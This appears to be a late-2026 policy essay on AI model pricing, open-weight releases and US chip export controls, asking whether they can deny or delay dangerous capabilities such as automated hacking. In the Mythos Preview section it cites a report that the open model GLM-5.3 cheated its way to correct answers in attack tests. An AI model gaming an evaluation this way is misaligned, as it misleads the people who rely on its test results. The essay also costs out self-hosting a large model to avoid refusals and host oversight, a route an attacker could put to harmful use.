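Agents make the price per token even less informative. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) broke down the cost of programming tasks at Kimi K3's list prices. At the model's low-effort setting, about 90 percent of the tokens were cached input, text the model had already processed and could reuse cheaply. Output was under 4 percent of the tokens but more than half of the cost. Epoch's 2025 series and Zhu's both assume three input tokens for every output token, far fewer than an agent uses.

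### What closed and open models cost

The newest open-weight models are not especially cheap to use. The Economist's article also gives the average cost per task in Artificial Analysis's tests in July 2026, which was $0.04 for DeepSeek's most capable model, $0.95 for Kimi K3 and $2.75 for Anthropic's Fable. Fable cost about 70 times as much as DeepSeek's model but only three times as much as Kimi K3, whose ability was much closer to Fable's.

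In October, *Same Context, Different Agents* found a wider gap on its data-analysis tasks, where OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cost $8.46 a task and a GLM model cost at most $0.055. Such gaps come partly from differences in how much work the models do. The agents that kept investigating cost $1.97 a task, while those that answered prematurely cost $0.18. A customer who needs a correct answer may have to pay for the extra work.

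Closed models can also be the cheapest. After OpenAI cut its prices in July, its models cost less per task than DeepSeek, Z.ai and MiniMax models with the same score, Latent Space reported. OpenAI claimed that Luna did better than Fable 5 on one test of professional work at nearly 99 percent lower cost. The comparison is OpenAI's own, but Luna's list price is not in doubt. A low price therefore does not show that a model is open, or that anyone else could supply it.

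### Who uses which models

OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to many models, publishes how many tokens each model handles. The Manhattan Institute reports that Chinese open-weight models had 1.2 percent of its tokens in late 2024 and nearly 30 percent at their peaks in 2025, and that Chinese companies had more than 45 percent by April 2026. According to The Economist, customers used the leading American and Chinese companies' models about equally in May. In June, use of the American models rose by two-thirds and use of the Chinese models tripled. If use was exactly equal in May, the Chinese models had about 64 percent of the combined tokens in June.

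The US government's order took Fable 5 offline that June. The Economist says the order led many companies to examine their dependence on a single developer and try open-weight models. The order can't explain the whole rise, since Z.ai also released GLM-5.2 that month and use of American models grew as well. Still, the rise is some evidence that customers who lose a closed model have alternatives.

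OpenRouter's figures overstate Chinese models' share of the market. They exclude customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, and they measure tokens rather than spending. If Chinese models cost a third as much per token as other models, 64 percent of the tokens would account for only about 37 percent of the spending.

### What a price says about denial

Falling prices matter most when an actor needs only a fixed level of capability, but often the price had stopped being an obstacle long before. At the costs Epoch calculated, answering 300 graduate-level science questions would have cost about $90 with o3 and 12 cents with Luna. A terrorist group could afford either. Model refusals or the loss of its account might stop the group, and OpenAI can refuse a customer just as easily at the lower price.

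Price matters more to an attacker who needs many attempts. The UK's AI Security Institute allowed up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt in its narrow hacking tasks. At DeepSeek V4 Flash's price, a thousand attempts of that length would cost about $700. The institute did not test V4 Flash, which is probably worse at hacking than the models it did test, but better models will reach that price. Defenders who assume that only well-funded attackers can afford to try everything will be wrong fairly soon.

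At the frontier, prices are almost no guide to whether denial works. Fable 5 had a list price, but for nearly three weeks no customer could buy it. Whether denial works depends on how many independent sellers there are. Only OpenAI decides who may use Luna, so a customer it turns away has to settle for another model. A customer turned away by one host of an open-weight model can try another host or download the weights.

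Prices are an even weaker guide to a rival state's total computing power. Better software can lower prices by letting every chip produce more tokens, but a state with a tenth of its rival's chips still gets only a tenth of the output. Chinese prices can be low even when chips are scarce. The Economist attributes the low prices partly to efficient designs that Chinese developers adopted because American restrictions had limited their computing power.

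### Running a very large model oneself

People have to run a model on their own hardware if every host refuses them or if they don't want a host to see their requests. The estimate below is for a model with 2.8 trillion weights, in the same class as Kimi K3. Developers can store each weight in two bytes, or compress it to one byte or half a byte with some loss of quality. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, and the estimate keeps a fifth of it free for the text the model is working on. Chips usually come in servers of eight, so the chip counts are rounded up to full servers.

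| Storage per weight | Size of the model | H100s needed | Rent at $2 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bytes | 5.6 terabytes | 88 | $176 an hour |
| 1 byte | 2.8 terabytes | 48 | $96 an hour |
| Half a byte | 1.4 terabytes | 24 | $48 an hour |

The last row roughly matches the size of Kimi K3's published file and the advice to run it on at least eight GB300s, which each have more than three times as much memory. Mozilla's recommended set-up is larger, probably because serving many people at once takes more memory and speed.

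Renting 24 chips costs about $35,000 a month. Buying them would cost around $480,000 before networking and cooling, at $20,000 a chip, which is roughly the price Amodei's figures for DeepSeek imply. Most individuals can't afford this, but a company, a university or a well-funded criminal group easily could. Renting or buying chips is seldom the cheapest option, however. At Kimi K3's price of $0.95 a task, a customer would have to run about 50 tasks an hour, day and night, before renting the chips became cheaper than paying Moonshot.

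A model can also run slowly without AI chips if its owner keeps the weights in an ordinary server's memory, which is much cheaper per gigabyte than memory on AI chips. If the model uses 100 billion of its weights for each token, at half a byte each, the server has to read 50 gigabytes per token. Memory that delivers 500 gigabytes a second would allow at most ten tokens a second, so writing a million tokens would take more than a day. That is too slow for a business, but a patient attacker could work with it, and controls on AI chips would not affect them.

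### When better answers take more computing

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argued in 2025 that developers were gaining less from making models bigger and more from other methods, including letting a model do much more computing each time it answers. Until then, almost anyone could use the best AI for very little money. If the best answers take a lot of computing, publishing a model's weights benefits people with plenty of chips most, because others can download the same model but can't get equally good answers from it.

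An early example is OpenAI's o3. On its highest setting, it cost about $3,000 per task on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, according to Gundlach and colleagues. Even if OpenAI had published o3 for anyone to download, a student could not have afforded to reproduce that result.

Epoch AI replied that such costs are real but temporary. It agreed with Ord that, for tasks a model can already do with enough computing, using more computing per answer often works better than more reinforcement learning. But later models need much less computing to do as well. *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (gu-log, 2026) reports that o4-mini used 43 million output tokens in April 2025 to score about 27 percent on a set of hard mathematics problems, and that GPT-5.2 got the same score with 5 million that December. If costs fell 13-fold each year, a $3,000 task would cost about $230 after one year and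 $18 after two.

Epoch's reply is convincing for any fixed ability. If a dangerous ability takes a lot of computing to use, poorer groups might have to wait an extra year or two after publication to use it. That would lengthen Toner's adaptation buffer but not make nonproliferation permanent.

Falling prices do not weaken Ord's point about competition at the frontier, where there is always a newer task that takes a great deal of computing. If Ord is right, a state with more chips can run more copies of a downloaded model and also get better answers from each copy. The more performance depends on computing at the time of use, the more a shortage of chips hurts a rival, even if every model is free.

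## Whether advanced chips are becoming easy to get

Withholding chips holds a rival back only while the rival cannot get enough of them another way. Chinese companies can buy chips designed in China, import the few American models that Washington licenses, buy smuggled ones, or rent American chips in other countries. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that renting supplies nearly a quarter of China's AI computing power and smuggling another fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. If so, more than 40 percent of China's AI computing power comes from routes that the US government is trying to close. Chinese companies would be unlikely to rent and smuggle so much if they could buy good enough chips at home.

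### Chinese and American chips

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips, and its Ascend chips are usually compared with Nvidia's. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), a summary of research by Epoch AI, compares the total computing power each company will produce in 2026, which is the number of chips times the speed of each. Huawei's flagship, the Ascend 950, is about a seventh as fast as Nvidia's B300 and half as fast as the 2022 H100. Huawei will make about 1.5 million chips and Nvidia about six million, so Huawei will produce roughly a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia.

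The table uses specifications from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. Speeds are in quadrillions of operations per second on 4-bit numbers, which developers increasingly use because a chip can process more of them at once than longer numbers. Where Nvidia publishes two speeds, the table gives the lower one.

| Chip | Release | Speed | Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) |
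|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 | Late 2025 | 15 | 8 |
| Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | 2 | 4 |
| Nvidia R200 | Late 2026 | 35 | 19.2 |
| Ascend 960DT | Early 2027 | 4 | 9.6 |
| Ascend 960PR | Mid-2027 | 8 | 2.4 |
| Ascend 970 | 2028 | 14 | 14.4 |
| Ascend 980 | 2029 | 28 | 38.4 |

If Huawei keeps to this plan, in 2028 it will sell a chip almost as fast as the one Nvidia released in 2025, and its 2029 chip will still be slower than Nvidia's 2026 one. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to stay about four years behind until 2030. The gap is smaller in memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read its memory, which often limits how quickly the chip can write an answer. The 950DT has half the bandwidth of the B300. Huawei's chips are therefore probably closer to Nvidia's at running models than they are in the speed column.

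The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimated that the best American chips were five times as powerful as Huawei's and forecast that the gap would reach 17-fold by 2027. Huawei has since brought its plans forward. On the newer figures, the gap would reach 17-fold only if Nvidia's 2027 chip were twice as fast as the R200 and the comparison used Huawei's slower 2027 chip. The gap still seems likely to widen, but it may not reach 17-fold by then.

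Huawei lags mainly because its manufacturer, SMIC, can't pack transistors as densely as TSMC does. Export controls cause this by keeping the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuit patterns, out of China. Somala and Bye doubt that Chinese substitutes will arrive before 2030. Huawei can make its chips larger, but this raises costs and causes more defects. It also plans to stack layers of transistors, but its AI chips won't have this until 2030, about two years after Nvidia's are expected to.

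Huawei's other answer is to connect more chips. Nvidia links 72 chips in a rack so that any two can exchange data at full speed. Huawei plans groups of 8,192, in which nearby chips exchange data quickly and distant ones more slowly. Clustered workstations had the same problem, though Huawei's links are far better than the office networks of 1995. Connecting more chips also takes a lot of electricity, which China has in abundance. Even so, *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates from satellite images and public sources that Huawei's flagship AI data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

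### What price, capacity and memory show

A falling price suggests that a product is becoming a commodity, but only if sellers can make enough of it. Without spare factory capacity, competition doesn't push prices towards cost. Ordinary computer memory is a standard product that several companies make, yet CXMT, China's biggest maker, reported a gross margin of about 85 percent on its main business for the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026).

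The list price of an AI chip is even less informative about denial, because it applies only to customers the seller is allowed to serve. The premium a Chinese buyer pays for a smuggled or rented Nvidia chip would be more useful. A large premium would show that the controls burden buyers even when they get around them, but smugglers' prices aren't public.

Production capacity is a clearer indicator. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, said in September 2026 that the company would not expand fully abroad because "we do not have enough capacity to even satisfy the demand in China". Huawei's output is growing, though. According to The Decoder, the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei shipped about 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and would ship 805,000 in 2025. Epoch's 1.5 million for 2026 would be nearly three times the 2024 figure. But SemiAnalysis said that this production relied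 on more than 2.9 million pieces of silicon that TSMC had made and Huawei had stockpiled despite the controls. The early numbers therefore overstate what China could make by itself.

SemiAnalysis thought the tighter limit was high-bandwidth memory. China has not been able to import it legally since December 2024, and no Chinese company can yet make it in volume. CXMT has sent samples of HBM3E, a recent generation, to Chinese chip designers, but only 20 to 30 percent of its output works, compared with about 70 percent at the South Korean company SK hynix. In tests, CXMT's chips performed more like the previous generation. Huawei designs its own high-bandwidth memory and doesn't say who makes it. Some chips for running models can use the ordinary memory found in phones and laptops, so the shortage restricts training models more than running them.

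China's chips would therefore fail the legal test of foreign availability on both quality and quantity. They are good enough for many jobs, but Huawei is already selling all it can make.

### Renting and smuggling

Chinese companies began renting American chips abroad because US export rules did not clearly prohibit it. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) banned exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" with headquarters in China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that BIS did not say whether this covered a data centre in Malaysia that kept the chips and sold only their computing power to a Chinese company. BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity fell outside its rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the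 top ten importers of American AI chips.

Analysts disagree about how much of its computing power China rents. ChinaTalk estimated more than a third in April 2026 and, after building a new model, roughly a fifth in November. Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, estimates about 30 percent, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*. Part of the uncertainty is about who the tenants are. ChinaTalk counted about 700,000 H100-equivalents added between January and October at sites in Johor, Malaysia, and Batam, Indonesia, but could only describe the tenants as "likely Chinese".

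ChinaTalk argues that a rented chip matters more to the best developers than an average Chinese one, because rented chips sit in much larger clusters. Counting only computing power that can train the most advanced models, it estimates the rented share at a third, or about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, which is about as much as Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk presents these numbers as illustrative.

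Smuggling is harder to count because the buyers hide it. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips, and the Commerce and Justice departments have confirmed a criminal investigation into it. Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, concluded that six leading models from four Chinese developers bear signs of training on Blackwell, a recent Nvidia generation that Chinese companies could only rent or smuggle. His analysis doesn't show whether the chips were rented or smuggled, and the same company could supply them either way. Megaspeed was at one point due to rent data-centre capacity in Malaysia, and a company in its position could ship its chips to China or rent them out.

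In November, Nvidia also told data-centre operators that at least 51 percent of their business must come from companies outside China, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole*. This rule would still let a very large data centre do nearly half its business with Chinese companies.

### The rule of November 2026

BIS issued a rule on rented chips on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. Its stated purpose is to undermine the ability of companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips, according to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. The main provisions are these:

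- *Threshold.* A licence is necessary when a data centre anywhere outside the United States gives a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the US rating of chip power. That is about 760 H100s, or about 330 of the newer B200s.
- *Licence countries.* Advanced AI chips shipped to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil need a licence whoever the customer is, because BIS thinks that chips sent there are especially likely to end up elsewhere. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments every month.
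- *Transition.* Data centres that already rent this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence, which means until 17 February 2027.

The same limits apply to companies from Macau and the other countries under US arms embargoes, including Russia and Iran. BIS will decide each application individually.

Operators add up the computing power of linked data centres, so they can't avoid the threshold by dividing one cluster between buildings. The rule also covers renting through an intermediary and foreign companies that train models for Chinese ones, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). It applies to chips already installed abroad if their owner starts renting them to Chinese customers. Exporters must ask a data centre's operator how it checks its customers, and if the operator won't answer, the law presumes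 the exporter knew of a forbidden use.

DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same arithmetic speed as H100s. The 760 H100s that the threshold allows would take about five months to do the same, running without interruption. The largest Chinese models of October 2026 used around 2 × 10^25 operations, about seven times as many as V3, and would take almost three years on those chips. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough chips without a licence to reproduce an old ability, but not enough in one place to keep up with new ones.

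A company might also rent just under the limit at several unconnected sites, which the text of the rule seems to permit. This would help it answer customers' requests, which it can divide between sites much more easily than a training run.

The rule has other gaps. It excludes computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as the software that chooses the next video in a feed, although Katten notes that, according to the rule's introduction, these too seem to need a licence after 90 days. ChinaTalk points out that the rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company could still rent chips in Virginia. ChinaTalk expects BIS to address this.

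BIS's legal authority to control chip renting is also open to question. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers to do so. The House passed a revised version, but Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that industry groups and foreign governments were wary of such broad power over an international service. BIS issued the rule without the new law, then claimed that the ban on renting had applied since 2023. A company that built a business on the earlier advice has reason to challenge that claim.

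The rule also closed a route to Chinese-designed chips made abroad. Previously, factories and packaging companies could themselves certify some advanced chips to clear them for Chinese designers. TSMC and Samsung have begun to pause some shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and Xiaomi, according to a Financial Times report cited by ChinaTalk. This could also reduce the supply of Chinese chips, but ChinaTalk did not estimate by how much.

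### How long the rule might delay China

ChinaTalk measures the rule's effect in months of compute delay, which is how much later Chinese companies get access to a given amount of computing power than they would have without the rule. The model counts chips in clusters of more than 2,000, including those rented abroad, because training a frontier model takes large clusters.

Its main result is that each additional 10 percentage points of China's rented computing that the rule stops delays China's frontier computing by slightly more than a month by the end of 2028. Stopping half of the rented computing would cause a delay of between five and six months, and stopping all of it would cause a delay of about a year.

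The share of rented computing that the rule stops, or its reach, depends on how much renting it legally covers, how much of that BIS licenses, and how much of the rest continues illegally. As an invented example, suppose the rule covers 95 percent of rented computing, BIS licenses a fifth of that, and 30 percent of the rest continues illegally. The reach is then 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 53 percent, and the delay is nearly six months. If BIS read the recommender exclusion so generously that the rule covered only half of rented computing, the reach would fall to 28 percent and the delay to about three months. According to ChinaTalk, uncertainty about reach accounts for about half of the spread in its results.

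The recommender exclusion could matter that much because DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites, gets 69 percent of its revenue from a company that ChinaTalk thinks is ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. ByteDance runs one of the world's largest recommender systems and also trains frontier models, and an inspector would have trouble telling which of the two a given chip was being used for.

ChinaTalk's model measures computing power, not what Chinese AI models can do. ChinaTalk expects the gap in ability to be narrower than the gap in computing power, since followers can copy methods, distil stronger models or steal weights. A six-month delay in compute therefore doesn't mean that Chinese models will fall six months further behind. ChinaTalk adds that serving even a copied model to many customers takes a lot of chips, and that the threshold is low enough to cover such large deployments.

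Before the rule, BIS had already stopped one large expansion of China's rented pool. ByteDance and Alibaba had applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. Those chips would have roughly doubled the pool, but BIS returned all the applications without a decision.

### What has happened since

By early December there was no evidence yet of how BIS would treat licence applications. BIS's guidance of 1 December repeated the February deadline, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). On 23 November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other South-east Asian companies on the Entity List, according to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026). But ChinaTalk doubted whether the department would enforce the rule after President Trump successfully pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate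 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had stepped down during a scandal over diverted chips.

Companies acted before the government did. Nvidia told manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Moonshot reportedly dropped a $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. Bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for a Malaysian site that would have served ByteDance. Lenders and suppliers probably fear punishment enough to avoid doubtful customers while the rules are unclear. Some may return if the first licences are generous.

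The effect on models is less certain. A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that its usual six months between major releases could stretch to 12 or more if it lost all its overseas computing, and that chips available in China could not make up the difference. Another source said that Z.ai's next flagship model, planned for November, could slip into 2027. The rule had been in force for only a week by then, so it can't be why the model was already late. The source partly blamed American companies' defences against distillation for the delay.

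Moonshot's position may also be unusual. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas Nvidia chips, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to build systems from its chips. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are also thought to have large stockpiles.

Chinese companies are looking for ways round the rule. Moonshot has tried to rent more chips in Europe, where data centres face the same threshold but don't need a licence for every shipment. A Chinese analyst suggested that middlemen could lease computing power in Japan or Kazakhstan. Many H200s are said to be in storage in Hong Kong, because the United States allows their sale to China but Beijing has in effect blocked their import to encourage companies to use Chinese chips. Beijing could relieve some of the shortage by letting them in.

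### Whether controls speed up China's chip industry

Huang and other opponents of tighter controls argue that refusing to sell chips pushes China to make its own and gives up the chance to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. If they are right, denying chips would work for a few years and then leave the United States with a stronger competitor and no influence over it.

Some recent history supports them. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* recounts that Chinese officials urged companies to use domestic chips after Washington restricted the H20 in 2025. By the time Trump approved the H200, Chinese companies were buying few of them, and sales to China made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. Xu says that Huawei's chips now outsell Nvidia's in China. He admits they are slower but says that Huawei, unlike Nvidia, can guarantee supply. Software is also becoming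 less of an obstacle, since DeepSeek has published tools that make Huawei's chips easier to use. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the shift to domestic chips could make Chinese AI less vulnerable over time, although he expects the gap with American models to widen first.

The same history also weakens the argument that American sales keep China dependent. Beijing turned away chips that it could have bought, which suggests that it wants independence whatever Washington sells, and sales can't keep China dependent if Beijing won't allow the purchases. Huang's supporters can answer that the earlier ban led Beijing to seek independence, but even with the ban lifted, Beijing would still know that Washington could reimpose it.

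Export controls can speed up Huawei only by supplying something it lacks, such as customers or money, and Huawei already has more customers than it can serve. Its shortages are in dense chip manufacturing and high-bandwidth memory, and US controls restrict both. Another hundred thousand orders from companies that can no longer rent chips in Malaysia would lengthen Huawei's waiting list without giving SMIC better machines. Over a longer period, the orders could justify new factories and give engineers more practice, so the argument that controls help Huawei is stronger for the 2030s than for 2027.

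Rhodium Group modelled two policies. In the first, Washington lets Chinese companies rent computing power from the big American cloud companies. In the second, it withdraws the H200 licences and enforces the limits on renting and smuggling. The table shows the ratio of computing power installed in the United States to the total available to Chinese companies under each policy.

| Policy | 2027 | 2030, if China expands chip production slowly | 2030, if it expands quickly |
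|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised renting | 7-fold | 5-fold | 3-fold |
| Strict enforcement | 12-fold | 17-fold | 5-fold |

Suppose Huang is completely right that strict controls make China's chip industry expand quickly and that supervised renting would have kept it slow. On these figures, the American lead in 2030 would be 5-fold either way, and strict enforcement would give a much larger lead in 2027. On Rhodium's numbers, controls would leave the United States worse off by 2030 only if they sped up China's industry even beyond Rhodium's optimistic case. After 2030, the controls could leave the United States worse off, because China would have a large chip industry of its own instead of still depending on American suppliers.

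The table leaves out the revenue that American companies lose, and Rhodium thinks Washington will most likely settle on a muddled policy between the two. Rhodium also thinks neither policy makes sense unless the smuggling and unsupervised renting routes are closed. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* reached a similar view in 2025. It argued that success would require preventing both large-scale smuggling and a viable Chinese alternative to Nvidia and TSMC, and that in each case controls could at best slow China down.

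Legal sales to China could weaken denial faster than Huawei does. The January 2026 licensing policy for chips like the H200 caps total shipments to China at half the equivalent shipments to American users, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). The cap is very high, so for now Beijing is doing more than it does to keep the number of H200s in China low.

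### Why free models still need chips

Tencent can download all of its competitors' open-weight models for free. But its president, Martin Lau, said the new rule "sets everyone back in China" and warned that Tencent's training of its own models would slow down. Alibaba, which has some of the best open models in the world, said it might scale back its data centre plans.

The number of chips needed to serve an AI model grows in proportion to the number of users. Suppose ten million people each have an AI agent that writes 50 tokens a second during working hours. If a server of eight chips produces 10,000 tokens a second, it can support 200 agents, so supporting all of them takes 50,000 servers, or 400,000 chips. That is a third of ChinaTalk's estimate of the frontier-grade computing that China rents. Using a free model doesn't change the number. A more efficient model would lower it, but people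 would probably then ask their agents to do more.

The more chips a company uses to run agents for customers, the fewer it has left for experiments and for training its next model. Big companies can pay for both, but smaller developers such as Moonshot and Z.ai aren't profitable and must keep releasing new models to raise money. If they can't rent enough chips, they may have to close or stop training their own models, and fewer companies would be publishing weights.

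Chinese models have stayed close to American ones, which is the hardest fact for supporters of chip controls to explain. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, yet the best Chinese models trail by only about six and a half months. Copying and distillation explain part of this, as does China's reliance on American chips for a large share of its best computing. But better models also come from better methods, and extra computing has diminishing returns. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2025 that halving a developer's training compute reduces its models' ability by about as much as better methods add in five months. If strict enforcement doubles the American advantage in computing, as Rhodium expects for 2027, China's best models might therefore fall behind by only a few more months.

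The same doubling would affect quantity much more, because it would halve the number of agents China could run for each American one. Denying compute therefore works mainly by limiting how much AI a rival can use, and the lag between the two countries' best models will not show whether it has succeeded.

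## The point at which wide access defeats each aim

A delay of a few months is worth only what defenders or governments can do with those months. Three quantities are enough for a rough test. Each is a number of months, and the clock starts on the day a developer first has the ability in question:

- *N* is how long the target would wait for the ability without the control.
- *D* is the extra delay that the control adds.
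- *A* is the time defenders need before they can cope with the ability in hostile hands.

With the control, the target gets the ability after N + D months. Defenders who need A months to prepare are vulnerable for A − (N + D) months, or zero if that is negative. Without the control, they would be vulnerable for A − N months. The control therefore shortens their vulnerability by min(D, A − N) months, or by nothing if A is less than N.

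The table uses an invented N of four months.

| A | D | Months vulnerable without the control | Months vulnerable with it | The control is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | Unnecessary for delay |
| 6 | 3 | 2 | 0 | Decisive |
| 12 | 3 | 8 | 5 | A partial help |
| 12 | 0 | 8 | 8 | Futile |

A good forecast also helps because it lets defenders start early. If they start work six months before any model has the ability, A falls by six months. In the third row, that would make the control decisive instead of partly helpful, although the control itself would be no stronger. This is why Toner starts her adaptation buffer at the forecast.

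N and D also differ from one control to another. For chip export controls, N is how far behind Chinese developers would be if they could buy any chips. For a developer that sells its model only to selected customers, N is how long attackers would have to wait if anyone could sign up.

### Why a short lag can hide an effective control

The lag that researchers measure is N + D. A measured lag of four months could mean that the controls add nothing (N is four and D is zero) or that open models would have caught up without the controls (N is zero and D is four).

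Estimating D from computing power gives implausible results. China's 16-fold disadvantage in AI computing power is four halvings. At about five months of progress per halving, its models should be about 20 months behind, but they are only six and a half months behind. If the controls had caused all 20 months, Chinese companies would be more than a year ahead without them. But American companies would have bought more chips than Chinese ones anyway, and copying makes up for a good part of the shortage.

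Comparing lags before and after a new control is more direct, but it needs a lot of data. Raschka's release-day lags for four leading open models vary by about 30 days around an average of 90. If that scatter is typical, it would take roughly eight such releases before a control and eight after it to distinguish a one-month delay from chance. It may therefore take several years to tell from the lag alone whether the November 2026 rule on rented chips added a month.

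### Where each aim fails

A permanent ban is meant to deny an ability forever, so no finite delay is long enough. It fails when anyone publishes the weights of a model with that ability or when the target can afford to reproduce it, whichever comes first. A follower with $5 million may have to wait one to four years before it can train a model that matches one that cost $500 million. Open models have recently caught up in two to ten months, so publication comes first as long as somebody publishes.

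The price of running the model is rarely an obstacle. AISI estimated that one full attempt at its simulated company network, using 100 million tokens, cost about $85 at list prices with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. The same attempt cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro got less far, but a group could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus.

Delay fails when D falls to zero, which can happen even if every company under the control obeys it. An ability spreads as soon as one supplier publishes it, so a control on some suppliers adds only the time until the first supplier outside it catches up. In early December 2026, when the best open model was Chinese, an American ban on publishing weights would have added no delay, while a Chinese ban would have added 84 days on Raschka's index. If American companies published the strongest open models,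 these numbers would be reversed.

Limits on a rival's total computing power fail only when the rival can get enough chips outside the controls to do what it wants. The Institute for Progress estimates that renting and smuggling supply more than 40 percent of China's AI computing power. If Washington closed both routes, China's remaining supply would have to grow by at least two-thirds to make up the loss, which might take a few years at Huawei's recent rate of growth. Matching the United States would take 16-fold growth even if American companies stopped buying chips. The limits already fail against a rival that only wants to reproduce an old model, because the chips a Chinese company may rent without a licence are enough to train one.

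Being first loses its value when useful performance reaches a ceiling, and test scores are a poor guide to when that happens. According to Axios, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, which tests how well a model finds known security flaws, so no model can be far ahead of it on that test. Tests of building attacks separate models much more clearly. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 never reached the most severe kind of attack on any of ExploitBench's 41 flaws, while the strongest closed models did so on 20 of them on average. In a 32-step simulated network, Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average and the strongest American models to step 28.5.

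The simulated network is becoming easy too. The two best closed models completed it in six and seven of ten attempts, and Kimi K3 completed it once. Open models may match the leaders' score within a release or two simply because the score cannot exceed 32 steps. Matching it would be weak evidence of how well they could attack networks with people defending them.

### Hacking and the restricted release of Mythos Preview

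In April 2026, Anthropic released Mythos Preview only through Project Glasswing, its programme for selected defenders. A main reason was the model's skill at turning software flaws into complete attacks, according to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). The restricted release is the clearest recent example of a company trying to give defenders more time.

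#### When an open model caught up

Claims that an open model had matched Mythos Preview began early. SecureWorld's *Alert* said in its headline that GLM-5.2, published in June, had just matched Mythos at finding bugs. But GLM-5.2 scored less than half as high as Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, which measures the ability to build attacks, the skill that had worried Anthropic.

GLM-5.3 did much better. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that it built complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench in Anthropic's own tests, compared with 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview. If the attempts were independent, two equally capable models would differ by at least that much about half the time. Z.ai published the weights at the end of August, so on this measure N + D was between four and five months.

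GLM-5.3 was further behind on broader measures. On Epoch AI's combined cyber score, it was level with closed models released before Mythos Preview. The security company Irregular gave it 13 simulated attacks, each with several dependent stages, and it completed three at least once, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. Irregular had first seen this kind of progress in closed models with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, about eight months earlier.

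#### How much delay the restriction added

Restricting Mythos Preview closed the quickest route to it, signing up as a customer. The benefit depends on how well a public version's safeguards would have worked. If attackers could have bypassed them immediately, N was close to zero and the restriction delayed attackers by four to five months. If the safeguards had held, attackers would have had to wait for an open model anyway, so the restriction added little delay. It may also have slowed Chinese developers by keeping the model's answers from distillers, but nobody has measured that.

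The only delay in this case that anyone can read off a calendar is the two weeks for which Z.ai held back its weights.

#### What defenders did with the time

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, was among the organisations with early access. Its security team had been working with AI models since February 2026. According to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, Claude Opus 4.6 led to 22 security fixes in one release, and an early version of Mythos Preview then led to 271 in a later one. This first round of repairs was finished by May, so A for it was about three months at most. The restriction was decisive for Mozilla if the safeguards on a public Mythos Preview would have failed; otherwise, Mozilla had enough time without it.

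Other companies also used the window. Epoch AI (2026) found that notable organisations published about 1,550 high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities in June, more than three times the monthly record before Anthropic's announcement. Organisations normally release a fix when they publish a flaw, but the count doesn't show how many people installed those fixes.

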